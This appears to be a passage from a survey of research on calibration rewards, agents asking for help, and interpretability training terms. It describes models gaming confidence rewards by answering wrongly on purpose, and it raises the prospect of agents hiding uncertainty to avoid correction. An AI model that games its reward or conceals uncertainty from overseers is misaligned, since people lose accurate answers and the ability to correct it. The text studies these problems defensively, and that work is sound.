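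A model can have a low calibration error even if its stated confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. For example, a model that is right 62% of the time would be perfectly calibrated if it stated 62% confidence for every question. Damani and colleagues therefore also measured how often a right answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one. On HotpotQA this happened 69% of the time with RLCR and 50% of the time with the ordinary reward, which is no better than chance.

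The RLCR model writes a short analysis of its uncertainty before it states its confidence as a number. Without this analysis, its calibration error rose to 0.09 on HotpotQA and 0.26 on the unfamiliar datasets. Asking the ordinary model to write the same kind of analysis helped much less, and its errors were 0.34 and 0.39. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the reward. The method also worked on two other base models, though for one, Qwen3-8B, the error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.36 to 0.23.

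### What remains miscalibrated

RLCR's average error on unfamiliar datasets, 0.21, is about half that of the base model but seven times its error on HotpotQA. Damani and colleagues describe such errors as "often high in an absolute sense". They also asked the model each question repeatedly and collected its different answers. At most one of these answers could be correct, so the confidences for each question should have added up to at most 1. On HotpotQA the sums were close to 1, but on unfamiliar datasets they often exceeded 1.

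Like any added term, the calibration reward applies only to the questions used in training, so how well calibration carries over to other questions has to be tested. In this experiment, the model's ability to rank its answers by confidence carried over better than its calibration did. On the unfamiliar datasets, it gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one 68% of the time, almost as often as on HotpotQA.

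Plaut's study of 15 chat models similarly found that the probabilities models assigned to their answers were miscalibrated but still predicted which answers were correct. On HotpotQA, the stated confidence of Damani and colleagues' ordinary model carried no information about which answers were right. But the probability it gave to the words of its answer was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one 72% of the time, despite a calibration error of 0.36.

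This helps a designer who has some marked answers from the new setting and can use them to choose a cut-off below which the model abstains. It helps much less where nobody has marked any answers yet, which is where abstaining matters most. The ranking can also get worse. On the unfamiliar datasets, the ordinary model's probabilities ranked a correct answer above a wrong one only 60% of the time.

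Wu and colleagues ran a harder test of transfer, training their small model with the RLCR reward on mathematics alone. On 100 very difficult mathematics problems, its smoothed calibration error was 0.177, compared with 0.560 after ordinary training, and its accuracy was slightly higher. On SimpleQA, a set of questions about obscure facts, its smoothed calibration error was 0.459, compared with 0.821 before training.

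They conclude that calibration is a "meta-skill" that a model can learn separately from knowledge. The improvement is real, but the model answered only 5.8% of the SimpleQA questions correctly, so stating 6% confidence every time would have made it far better calibrated. They also describe its calibration as on par with Gemini-2.5-Pro's and Grok-4's, two much larger models. This is fair for Gemini, which had an error of 0.451, but the errors for Grok-4 and GPT-5 were lower, at 0.307 and 0.098.

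Their best method on mathematics transferred worse. It took the model's confidence from the critic, a second network that their reinforcement learning algorithm trains to predict how much reward the model will get. The calibration error was only 0.061 on the difficult mathematics problems but 0.665 on SimpleQA. Good calibration in training conditions is therefore a poor guide to which method will be well calibrated in other conditions.

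### How to game a confidence reward

A model can be perfectly calibrated by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating a confidence of zero. If the Brier score is the whole reward, this earns 0, the highest possible score. A genuine attempt that has a chance $p$ of being correct, with a stated confidence of $p$, earns $-p(1-p)$ on average, which is negative unless $p$ is 0 or 1.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model using only a calibration reward. They used two mathematics datasets (BigMath and DeepMath-103K), HotpotQA, and their own version of HotpotQA with some paragraphs removed, and accuracy fell below 0.1% on all four. Damani and colleagues saw the same collapse on HotpotQA and avoided it by applying the calibration reward only to the part of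 the output where the model discusses and states its confidence, which kept accuracy at 62.0%.

Adding credit for right answers does not always solve the problem. The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, gives $\ln q$ for a right answer and $\ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one. If a right answer earns an extra point, an honest model expects

$$p + p \ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

At $p = 0.6$ this is about −0.07, while a deliberately wrong answer with confidence near zero earns about 0. An honest attempt has a higher expected reward only when the model's chance of being right is above roughly 65%.

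Damani and colleagues used a guessing game to show that a model can game the logarithmic score. The model saw up to five random draws from a set of five options with unknown probabilities, and had to predict the next draw. It could also give an invalid answer with a confidence of zero. When trained with the logarithmic score, it soon gave the invalid answer almost every time, so its calibration was perfect and its accuracy was zero. With RLCR, it kept guessing and was right 34.4% of the time, with a calibration error of 0.02. But when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA with the logarithmic score, it did not collapse into giving invalid answers. They suspect that gaming depends on both the data and the model's size.

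Tan and colleagues later found this kind of gaming on ordinary datasets. They also tried doubling the Brier penalty, which makes an honest attempt earn $2p^2 - p$ and lose points whenever $p$ is below one half. The table gives the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on HotpotQA with some paragraphs removed.

| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
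| Right answers and logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Right answers and doubled Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |

The two flawed rewards caused the largest proportional drop in accuracy on hard questions, which suggests that the model was failing selectively. Developers could easily miss this, because total accuracy may still rise during training. On DeepMath-103K, accuracy with both flawed rewards was below 0.1% at every level of difficulty. On BigMath, where ordinary training reached 95% on easy questions, the doubled penalty made almost no difference.

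Some of the gaming looked a lot like abstaining. By the end of training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of zero. The doubled penalty might suit a designer who wanted the model to give up on any question it had less than an even chance of answering correctly, but the designers had not chosen this threshold and might not know that the reward contained one. An invented answer is also worse than "Unknown" for anyone who doesn't check the stated confidence.

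Wu and colleagues found a related problem when a model states a confidence for each step of a solution but only the final answer is marked. They first multiplied these confidences to get a confidence for the whole solution. Ten steps at 80% each give about 11%, which is sensible for a wrong solution even though the model is overconfident about the individual steps. Using the lowest confidence instead encourages the model to identify the weakest step. This reduced the calibration error for individual steps from 0.311 to 0.258, with GPT-5 judging which steps were correct.

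### Rewards that resist gaming

Tan and colleagues work out which rewards give a model no reason to fail on purpose. Let $f(q)$ be the reward for a right answer with confidence $q$, and $g(q)$ the reward for a wrong one. They prove that a reward is safe from this kind of gaming exactly when there is a function $h$, never positive, such that

$$h(q) = \frac{f'(q)}{q-1} = \frac{g'(q)}{q}$$

and when, at the lowest confidence, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one.

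The condition on $h$ makes honesty optimal. As the stated confidence $q$ increases, the expected reward changes at the rate $(q-p)\,h(q)$, so if $h$ is negative, the reward rises until $q$ reaches the chance of success $p$ and then falls. The condition at the lowest confidence makes effort worthwhile, because an honest model's expected reward grows with $p$ at the rate $f(p) - g(p)$. Since $f$ never falls and $g$ never rises as confidence increases, this rate is positive at every confidence if it is positive at the lowest.

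For RLCR, $h$ is always −2, and both rewards are zero at zero confidence, so the method passes. With the doubled Brier penalty, a right answer at zero confidence earns −1 and a wrong one earns 0, so a model that expects to do badly earns more by getting every answer wrong. The ordinary reward also passes, with $h = 0$, but it gives the model no reason to state an honest confidence.

The logarithmic score is safe if it is divided by about 5.3 and confidences below about 0.5% are not allowed. Tan and colleagues tested the scaled-down score without the confidence limit, and accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary training.

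Rewards that satisfy these conditions can still treat overconfidence and underconfidence differently. Under RLCR, a model whose true chance of being right is 0.7 loses 0.04 in expected reward whether it states 0.5 or 0.9. One alternative in the paper gives $q$ for a right answer and $q + \ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one. The same model then loses about 0.05 by stating 0.5 and about 0.13 by stating 0.9. Across most of the models and datasets, rewards that were harsher on overconfidence produced less confident models. Such rewards could suit a medical adviser, for whom a confident mistake is much worse than an unnecessary warning.

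But a reward may still be hard to learn from even if the model gains nothing by answering wrongly. On DeepMath-103K, this alternative reduced accuracy on easy questions from 53.1% to 33.1%, while RLCR's accuracy was 51.1%. The conditions rule out one bad incentive, but developers still have to train a model to find out how else a reward affects it.

They also have to decide what an honest answer is when a question lacks the information needed to answer it. Tan and colleagues leave open whether the model should reply "not enough information" with full confidence or guess with a confidence near zero. A single confidence score also doesn't show whether the model's uncertainty is epistemic, the kind that asking a person could resolve.

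## Learning when to ask for help

An agent that knows it is uncertain still has to decide whether to ask for help. People's time is limited, and much of what an agent doesn't know makes no difference to what it should do. The natural rule is to ask when the loss an answer is expected to prevent outweighs the burden of asking. Designers can build this rule into an objective by penalizing the agent for each question, but the result depends heavily on the size of the penalty.

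### The price of a question

Suppose the coffee robot can make coffee, worth 1, only by reaching across the counter and knocking over the vase. Breaking it costs 10 if the owner values it and nothing otherwise, and the robot gives the first case a probability $p$. Going ahead is worth $1 - 10p$ on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the robot asks, at a price $c$, it makes the coffee only when the owner doesn't mind, which is worth $(1-p) - c$. Asking is therefore the best choice when

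$$\frac{c}{9} < p < 1 - c$$

If the penalty for asking is 0.45, the robot asks for help when $p$ is between 5% and 55%. Suppose $p$ varies from 2% to 10% across the kitchens where the robot works. The robot then asks in every kitchen if the penalty is below 0.18, and never asks if it is above 0.9.

If the objective ignores vases altogether, going ahead is always worth 1, and the robot won't give up any reward for an answer. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), a survey, makes the general point that an answer can't have positive information value unless it changes the agent's beliefs, its permissions or the value of its later actions. A penalty for asking questions works only if the objective also includes the harm, or if the agent is uncertain about the objective itself. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes an agent that incurs a penalty each time it asks to see a reward. Ideally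 it asks only in the two states it could choose to avoid, because it will pass through the others whatever it learns.

The penalty for asking should also cover the person's effort in answering, which *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) subtracts as a separate term. An agent may also be able to find the answer itself. In an example from *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), the best policy is to ask immediately if the penalty is 1.5 or less. If the penalty is 8, the agent should ask only after three failed searches, and if it is 60, after six.

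Some designers set an uncertainty threshold for asking for help instead of a penalty. In *When to ASK*, Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues (2026) trained agents to cross a grid with holes in it, and had them consult a language model whenever their measured uncertainty was above a threshold. The best threshold was high for language models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, because their advice was unreliable, but with a 72-billion-parameter model it could be so low that the agent asked at almost every step. On maps of the size used in training, asking didn't improve the agents' results.

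### Heaven or Hell

An agent that learns by trial and error which questions are worth asking would have to make some of the mistakes that the questions are meant to prevent, and some mistakes are permanent.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates this with the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An agent has two actions. One leads to a state where it earns a reward of 1 at every step forever, and the other to a state where it earns 0 forever. The agent can't tell which action is which in advance, and it can't go back after trying one. An agent that guesses loses about half of the available reward on average, however long it runs.

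Most theory avoids the problem by assuming that an agent can recover from any error, for instance because somebody resets it. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar et al., 2022) trained simulated robots to recognize when they were stuck, as when an arm has pushed an object off a table, and to call a person. On some tasks the robots needed only about 100 interventions in 3 million steps. This works well when a person can reverse the error, but nobody can undo a car crash. Other theories judge an agent only on how well it does after its errors. By that standard, an agent whose errors have left it with only equally bad options does perfectly, because no available action is better than the one it takes.

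### A guarantee for an agent with a mentor

A mentor who knows which action leads to Heaven can solve the problem by answering one question. The problem is hard when the world has so many states that the agent never sees the same one twice and can't ask about each of them.

In Plaut and colleagues' model, the agent starts with no knowledge and never observes its reward. At each step it may ask the mentor, who shows what they would do in that state. Regret is the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's, when both start from the same state and then act independently. If the agent ends up in Hell while the mentor is in Heaven, regret grows at every later step. Plaut and colleagues want both the regret and the number of questions to grow more slowly than the number of steps $T$, so that the agent eventually performs about as well as the mentor while rarely asking for help. They keep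 the two quantities separate because they see no clear way to weight one against the other.

Their central assumption, local generalization, is that advice for one state is nearly as good in a similar one. Let $\mu(s,a)$ be the probability of avoiding catastrophe when taking action $a$ in state $s$, and let $\pi^m(s)$ be the mentor's action there. Then for any two states,

$$\big|\mu(s, \pi^m(s)) - \mu(s, \pi^m(s'))\big| \le L\,\|s - s'\|$$

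The left side is the difference in safety between the correct action for $s$ and the action the mentor would take in $s'$. The right side is the distance between the two states times a constant $L$. For example, a doctor's advice about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray probably also holds for a 3.1 mm spot.

At each step, an ordinary learning algorithm proposes an action based on the mentor's earlier answers. The agent then searches its record of unfamiliar states for the nearest one where the mentor took that action. If that state is farther away than a threshold $\varepsilon$, the agent asks the mentor what to do, copies the mentor's action and adds the current state to its record. Otherwise it takes the proposed action. The agent also asks at random on a small share of steps, and these answers keep improving the learning algorithm.

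The threshold limits the damage from each mistake. If the proposed action is wrong in a familiar state, the mentor still chose the same action in a state within $\varepsilon$ of it, so the mistake adds at most $L\varepsilon$ to the chance of catastrophe. The threshold also limits the number of questions, because a bounded space can hold only a limited number of points that are all at least $\varepsilon$ apart.

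To bound the total risk, Plaut and colleagues shrink the threshold as the planned number of steps grows. In a space with $n$ dimensions they set $\varepsilon = T^{-2/(2n+2)}$. The number of mistakes grows roughly as $T^{1/(2n+2)}$, so the added chance of catastrophe over the whole run is roughly

$$L \times T^{\frac{1}{2n+2}} \times T^{\frac{-2}{2n+2}} \;=\; L\,T^{\frac{-1}{2n+2}}$$

This risk falls towards zero as $T$ increases. It has to, because the agent can lose all its remaining reward, up to $T$, in a single catastrophe. Multiplying the risk by $T$ gives a regret of roughly $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, and the number of questions grows at the same rate.

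That grows more slowly than $T$, but only slightly when $n$ is large. Ignoring constants, an agent in a one-dimensional world asks for help on about 3% of a million steps. In ten dimensions it asks on about 53% of them, and it would need $10^{44}$ steps to bring this down to 1%. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. They expect an agent with some initial data would need to ask far fewer questions, since it wouldn't have to cover the whole space by asking.

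### What the guarantee depends on

Without local generalization, the agent can't use the mentor's answer in one state to judge whether the same action is safe in another, and avoiding catastrophe is impossible in general. Even with local generalization, the agent needs to know a reasonably simple class of policies that includes the mentor's. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), an earlier paper from the same line of research, proves that if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, an agent that asks on a vanishing share of steps can do arbitrarily badly, even with a mentor who never causes a catastrophe.

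The agent doesn't need to know $L$, but it must measure distances between states perfectly. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of out-of-distribution situations, which nobody has. If the coffee robot represents a counter only by its mugs and ingredients, a counter with a vase on it is at distance zero from one without, so the robot will treat the situation as familiar and won't ask for help. Much of the difficulty therefore lies in choosing the representation, though recognizing an unfamiliar situation may still be easier than knowing what to do about it.

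This guarantee, like Cohen and Hutter's, is relative to the mentor, so the agent may break the vase if the mentor would. It also includes the losses along the way, which theirs does not.

### Abstaining without a mentor

In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) consider an agent that cannot ask for help. It has a policy from earlier training that works in familiar situations, and at each step it either follows this policy or abstains. Abstaining earns a reward of 0. Following the policy may earn a positive reward, but in unfamiliar situations it may cause an arbitrarily large loss. The agent sees this reward or loss only if it follows the policy, so it learns nothing by abstaining.

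Liaw and Plaut represent the most familiar situation as a point where the policy earns a positive reward, and assume that the reward changes gradually with distance from that point. If the reward there is 1 and changes by at most 2 per unit of distance, acting at a distance of 3 loses at most 5, but acting at a distance of 100 could lose 199. The algorithm divides the space into small regions. The agent acts in nearby regions until it has enough evidence that the reward is negative, and always abstains in distant ones. The boundary between nearby and distant regions is farther out when the agent has more steps ahead, because it has more time to recover from small losses.

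If the situations arrive independently from one fixed distribution, the regret against the best possible policy grows more slowly than time. Liaw and Plaut prove that no algorithm can achieve this if every situation is far from the familiar point, because there is no safe place to start exploring. The method replaces the mentor with a reward signal, so the reward must reflect the harm.

### Do language-model agents ask?

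Language-model coding agents can already ask their users questions, but they often guess instead. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) measures this with 300 tasks, half in software engineering and half in writing SQL database queries. Annotators removed or obscured three to five pieces of essential information in each task. For example, one task asks for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agent can put questions to a tool, which returns the missing information if the question targets one of these gaps and replies "irrelevant question" if it doesn't.

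Agents usually discover gaps in a task only as they work. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps in the SQL tasks when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description.

Counting successful questions would reward an agent for asking about everything, so Trinh and colleagues combine two measures. Precision is the share of questions that target a real gap, and recall is the share of gaps that the agent asks about:

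$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

An agent that finds four of five gaps by asking 50 questions has 80% recall but 8% precision, so its Ask-F1 is only 14.5%.

The table gives the share of tasks that each model solved within three attempts, first with all the information and then when it had to ask.

| Model | SQL, full information | SQL, must ask | SQL Ask-F1 | Software, full information | Software, must ask | Software Ask-F1 |
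|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 22.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 32.1% | 67.3% | 1.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 44.5% | 84.7% | 5.3% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 57.5% | 69.1% | 9.4% | 29.9% |

The drop is large partly because Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that models almost never solved without the missing information. It still shows that the models had the skill to do the work but didn't ask for the information they needed. GPT-5.4 asked 1.7 questions per SQL task, though the average task had four gaps. Gemini asked 6.6, but only 36% of them were relevant. Ask-F1 is an imperfect predictor of success, however, since Claude had the lowest Ask-F1 in the table on the software tasks and solved the most of them.

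These scores may not last. GPT-5.5 solved 29% of all the tasks when it had to ask, compared with 9% for GPT-5.4.

### A reward for useful questions

Ask-F1 gives a model little feedback during a long task, so Trinh and colleagues turned it into a reward that is easier to learn from. The model earns 0.3 for each question that targets a gap and loses 0.1 for each question that is irrelevant or asks again about a resolved gap. At the end of the task, it also earns a reward equal to the share of gaps it found.

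This reward implies a price. In a task with four gaps, finding one more adds 0.25 to the final reward. A question with a chance $p$ of finding one is therefore worth

$$0.3p - 0.1(1-p) + 0.25p \;=\; 0.65p - 0.1$$

which is positive when $p$ is above about 15%. A model trained on this reward should ask even when it expects most of its questions to be useless. That may suit models that ask too little, but it would annoy a busy user.

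Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, an open model, on 120 tasks from one domain and tested it on 30 new tasks from each domain. Precision, recall and the share of tasks solved all improved in the training domain, although the model wasn't rewarded for solving tasks. Training only on SQL also improved performance on software tasks, and vice versa, but these gains were smaller.

They conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty it could not resolve, and not just habits specific to one domain. This is plausible, but both domains use the same question tool, the same kinds of gap and the same simulated human, and every task has at least three gaps. A model could therefore do better in both domains by learning that tasks in this format always have gaps. An experiment with some complete tasks would have distinguished the two explanations.

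### Paying for information

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, do include questions that need no clarification. Their method, CIGAsk, rewards a model for the accuracy of its final answer and adds two terms. One pays for the information that a question obtains. A frozen copy of the model estimates the probability of the correct answer $y^*$ with and without the user's reply $u$, given the conversation $h$:

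$$\text{IG} = \log P_{\text{ref}}(y^* \mid h, u) - \log P_{\text{ref}}(y^* \mid h)$$

If the reply raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.6, the gain is $\ln 3$, or about 1.1, and the reward increases by 0.3 times that amount. The other term uses labels that mark each query as ambiguous or clear. It adds 0.3 if the model asks about an ambiguous query, and subtracts 0.3 if the model fails to ask about an ambiguous query or asks about a clear one.

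In one example, a user asked for a company's "operating loss carryforward amount" from a table covering both 2018 and 2019. A model without this training asked for "more context", got no useful information and gave a wrong figure. The CIGAsk model asked which period the user meant and then answered correctly.

Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on financial questions and removed each term of the training objective in turn. The answer score measures how many words the answer shares with the correct one.

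| Reward | Answer score | Asks about ambiguous queries | Asks about clear queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| With information gain | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| With ambiguity term | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| With both | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |

In the first row, the model rarely asked questions even though asking carried no penalty, so a high penalty isn't the only reason an agent may fail to ask. The model started from a version that never asked, and a model that never asks can't learn that asking helps. The information reward has the same weakness, since it applies only after the model has asked something. The ambiguity term gets the model to ask, and the information reward makes its questions more useful.

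The trained model still asks many unnecessary questions. About 16% of the queries in this dataset are ambiguous. If that share holds in the test set, roughly three in five of the queries the model asks about are already clear.

Li and colleagues retrained the model on each dataset with the same settings, which is mostly what they mean when they say that the method transfers across datasets. They also tested the model on two sets of general-knowledge questions that it had not trained on. It asked for clarification on only 5.6% of one set and 9.4% of the other, and answered slightly better than the original model. This suggests that it doesn't ask indiscriminately in a new setting, but Li and colleagues did not select those questions for ambiguity, so the result doesn't show that the model asks when it should. They trained with one random seed, and the model's clarifying questions were answered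 by a language model that knew exactly what the user meant.

A simulated user can also make the information reward easy to game. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, warn that if the user reveals the goal when asked a vague question, the model earns the reward without learning to ask good ones. Their simulated user gives details only when a question is specific and relevant. They trained a small model on retail tasks to ask questions on behalf of other agents, then tested it on airline tasks with different tools. The agents solved 17.3% of the airline tasks, up from 14.3% without clarification. This is better evidence of transfer than retraining on the new tasks would be, but there were only 50 airline tasks, so the gain is one or two tasks.

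### Letting agents quit

The simplest intervention is to tell a language-model agent in its prompt that it can quit a task, without changing any reward. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri et al., 2025) tested this with 12 models on 144 tasks with simulated tools. Another language model scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness.

Mentioning the option to quit raised the average safety score by 0.17 and lowered helpfulness by 0.01. A longer prompt told agents to quit if they couldn't rule out negative consequences or needed more information to act safely. It raised safety by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. Safety scores rose more for proprietary models than for open ones, by 0.64 on average, though some of them also lost more helpfulness.

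These are good results for a few lines of text, but Plaut, who worked on the experiment, notes that the experiment lacks an important control. The longer prompt also tells the agent to think about harm, and the team didn't test a prompt that did this without offering the option to quit. The improvement may therefore come from the instruction to think about harm and not from the option to quit. The team plans to add this comparison.

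### Overloaded, annoyed or deceived supervisors

Agents that rarely ask for help can still ask more questions than people can answer. If 1,000 agents each make 500 decisions a day and ask about 1% of them, people have to answer 5,000 questions a day. At a minute each, that would take about ten people working full-time. Plaut accepts that asking may become impractical when there are too many agents per supervisor, but argues that developers shouldn't deploy agents in high-stakes settings without at least partial supervision. He expects commercial pressure to lead some developers to do so anyway, which is why he studies abstaining without a mentor.

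This reply is fair as a standard for surgery or driving. It is less helpful for an ordinary office assistant, whose mistakes do less harm but whose users can easily turn off the questions. A higher penalty for asking would reduce the number of questions, but the agent would drop the ones it estimates to be least valuable, and those estimates may be wrong in an unfamiliar situation.

Plaut argues that supervision is easier when agents choose when to ask for help than when people have to find the problems themselves. The experiments on language models only partly support this. An agent that asks about many clear queries also teaches its users to answer without thinking, and the guarantee for agents with a mentor assumes that the mentor's answers don't get worse with repetition.

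An agent might also hide its uncertainty to avoid being corrected. Plaut proposes making agents uncertain about their objective, as in the off-switch game. He points to the mentor theorem as an example of how this could work, but the theorem doesn't really address the objection. Under its algorithm, the agent asks for help whenever a distance exceeds a threshold because the designers wrote that rule, and it never weighs whether asking serves its goals.

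An advantage of a fixed rule is that the agent doesn't have to report its own uncertainty, because a separate detector can measure how unfamiliar the situation is and call the supervisor. The difficulty is building a detector that works. In the video game CoinRun, several established detectors did no better than asking for help at random.

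## Terms that make a model easier to read

Humility terms help only if an agent, or a detector attached to it, registers a problem. Interpretability terms are meant to help people notice problems. Some make the network's internal calculations simpler or get them to use ideas that people recognize. Others reward output that people can check, such as a clear solution to a problem or an honest report of a broken rule, without targeting the internal calculations.

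Terms that shape the network usually have the form

$$\text{minimize } \ L_{\text{task}}(W) + \lambda\,\Omega(W)$$

where $W$ stands for all the network's parameters, also called weights, and $\Omega$ is a score for how hard the network is to read. Training changes the parameters in small steps, so designers need a score that responds smoothly to each step. Most natural measures of readability don't.

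### Short decision trees

Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*, measured how many yes-or-no questions a person would have to answer to reproduce a network's prediction by hand. They trained a decision tree to copy the network's predictions, ran examples through the tree, and averaged the number of questions each one needed. If 60 of 100 patients need two questions and the other 40 need five, the average is 3.2.

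A small change in the network's parameters may leave the tree unchanged or suddenly rearrange it, so training can't use this average directly. The team therefore trained a small second network to estimate the average from the main network's parameters, and used the estimate as $\Omega$. They retrained this estimator once every 25 passes through the data, which raised the average time per pass by about 4% in one speech task.

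They tested the method on hourly records of 11,786 intensive-care patients with sepsis. They measured prediction quality by AUC, the chance that the network ranks a patient who had the outcome above one who didn't. For trees that needed between two and ten questions on average, AUC was 0.05 to 0.1 higher than with the usual penalties on parameter size.

A sepsis specialist found the tree for mechanical ventilation sensible because it used measures of breathing quality. The tree for deaths in hospital, oddly, predicted high mortality for some young patients without organ failure and low mortality for others who had it. This led to hypotheses about variables missing from the records, which is the kind of discovery an interpretability term is meant to make possible.

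However, the specialist was reading a tree that only approximates the network. Across the tasks, the trees agreed with their networks on 81% to 93% of test examples, with the lowest agreement for deaths in hospital. Requiring short trees also limits what a network can predict. To reach an AUC of 0.88 for ventilation, the network needed a tree with an average of 60 questions, far too many to work through by hand. Wu and colleagues reduced this to 28 by combining the network with a simpler statistical model that people could already inspect.

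### Marking what should not matter

People sometimes know that part of an input is irrelevant, even if they can't describe how the network should use the rest. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, turned this knowledge into a penalty:

$$\lambda \sum_{n,d} \Big( A_{nd}\, \frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}} \sum_k \log \hat{y}_{nk} \Big)^2$$

Here $x_{nd}$ is feature $d$ of example $n$, such as the brightness of one pixel, and $\hat{y}_{nk}$ is the probability that the network gives to class $k$. People set $A_{nd}$ to 1 if the feature should not matter for that example and to 0 otherwise. The derivative measures how much the output would change if the feature changed slightly, so the penalty is larger when the network is more sensitive to the features people have marked. The penalty is already smooth, so this method needs no second network.

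In the best-known experiment, the team put a small grey patch in one corner of each image of a handwritten digit. The patch's shade identified the digit in the training images (180 for every 3 and 80 for every 7, for example) but was random in the test images. An ordinary network got 99.6% of the training images right but only 55% of the test images. The same kind of network scored 96% on test images without patches. When the researchers marked the patches as irrelevant, accuracy on the images with random patches rose to the same 96%.

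The penalty fixed the problem because somebody knew the patch was irrelevant and wrote that into the objective. The experiment doesn't show that readable networks cope better with distributional shift, because the ordinary network was already readable enough for its gradients to show that it relied on the patch. The same penalty could not teach the coffee robot about vases, because it can only train a network to ignore things, and the robot should take vases into account.

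The penalty also needs marked examples and a suitable weight. On a set of small coloured images, a network needed about 1,000 marked examples, or 5% of the data, to switch from one rule to another. Fifty were enough if every training batch included some of them. Designers can't choose the weight $\lambda$ by checking accuracy on held-out training data, because those data contain the same misleading patch. Ross and colleagues suggest raising $\lambda$ until the penalty and the task loss are about the same size.

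They also tried training without the marks. They trained one network, then another with a penalty on the features the first had relied on most. On the digits with patches, the second network recovered the normal accuracy, although later networks in the series sometimes went back to using the patch. People still have to look at the networks and decide which one is right for good reasons.

### Concept bottlenecks

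A doctor may find it easier to check a network's intermediate conclusions than its use of individual pixels. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained networks to grade arthritis from knee X-rays by first estimating ten clinical features, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint. The final grade depends only on those ten numbers. In the joint version of the method, the loss for an X-ray $x$ with grade $y$ and clinical features $c_1, c_2, \dots$ is

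$$L_Y\big(f(g(x)),\, y\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x),\, c_j\big)$$

where $g$ estimates the features and $f$ turns them into a grade. To build such a model, engineers resize one layer of an ordinary network to have one unit per concept and add the second loss. The main expense is that somebody has to label the concepts in the training data.

A radiologist who disagrees with the model about a bone spur can change that number and see the effect on the grade. In a simulation of such corrections, correcting two concepts cut the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. Before any corrections, the joint model's error was 0.418 and an ordinary network's was 0.441, so making the model readable did not make it less accurate here. In a task with 200 species of birds and 112 attributes such as wing colour, the joint model misidentified 19.9% of the birds and the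 ordinary network 17.5%. Training $f$ and $g$ separately instead of jointly raised the error from 19.9% to 24.0%.

Koh and colleagues also tested the bird models under distributional shift. They pasted each species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network got 62.7% of the test birds wrong, and the joint model still got 48.2% wrong. The joint model probably did better because many species share attributes such as wing colour, so it learned each attribute against many backgrounds. This result is better evidence than the digits with patches, because the researchers did not specify in training that backgrounds were irrelevant. However, they do not expect an arbitrary set of concepts to help.

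### Concepts that carry hidden information

If the concept loss has too little weight, the numbers in the bottleneck can stop matching the concepts they are named after. In one X-ray model with a concept-loss weight of 0.01, replacing the estimated concepts with the true ones made the predicted grades slightly less accurate.

Researchers call the general problem leakage. A model could report "black wings" with a confidence of 0.91 for one species and 0.93 for another. Both mean "yes" to a person, but the rest of the network can use the difference to tell the species apart. Formally, leakage of this kind occurs when

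$$I(\hat{C}_j; Y) > I(C_j; Y)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The model's version of the concept, $\hat{C}_j$, then reveals more about the final answer $Y$ than the true concept $C_j$ does. In an example from *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), a model that classifies people as male or female hides the name of a basketball team in the concept "young". Since leakage doesn't lower accuracy, developers can easily miss it.

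One remedy for leakage is to pass on only a yes or no for each concept, but such strict bottlenecks often lose accuracy because the list of concepts leaves out information that the task needs, according to the survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026). A later design recovers some of that accuracy by representing each concept as a list of numbers, but this tends to make leakage worse, according to *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025).

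*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is worth having. Lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete in practice, and if nobody has labelled "scales", a model can't reliably recognize reptiles from the remaining concepts alone. On this view, the practical test is whether predictions improve when people correct the concepts. Developers can train for this by including in the training objective the task loss the model would have if every concept were set to its true value.

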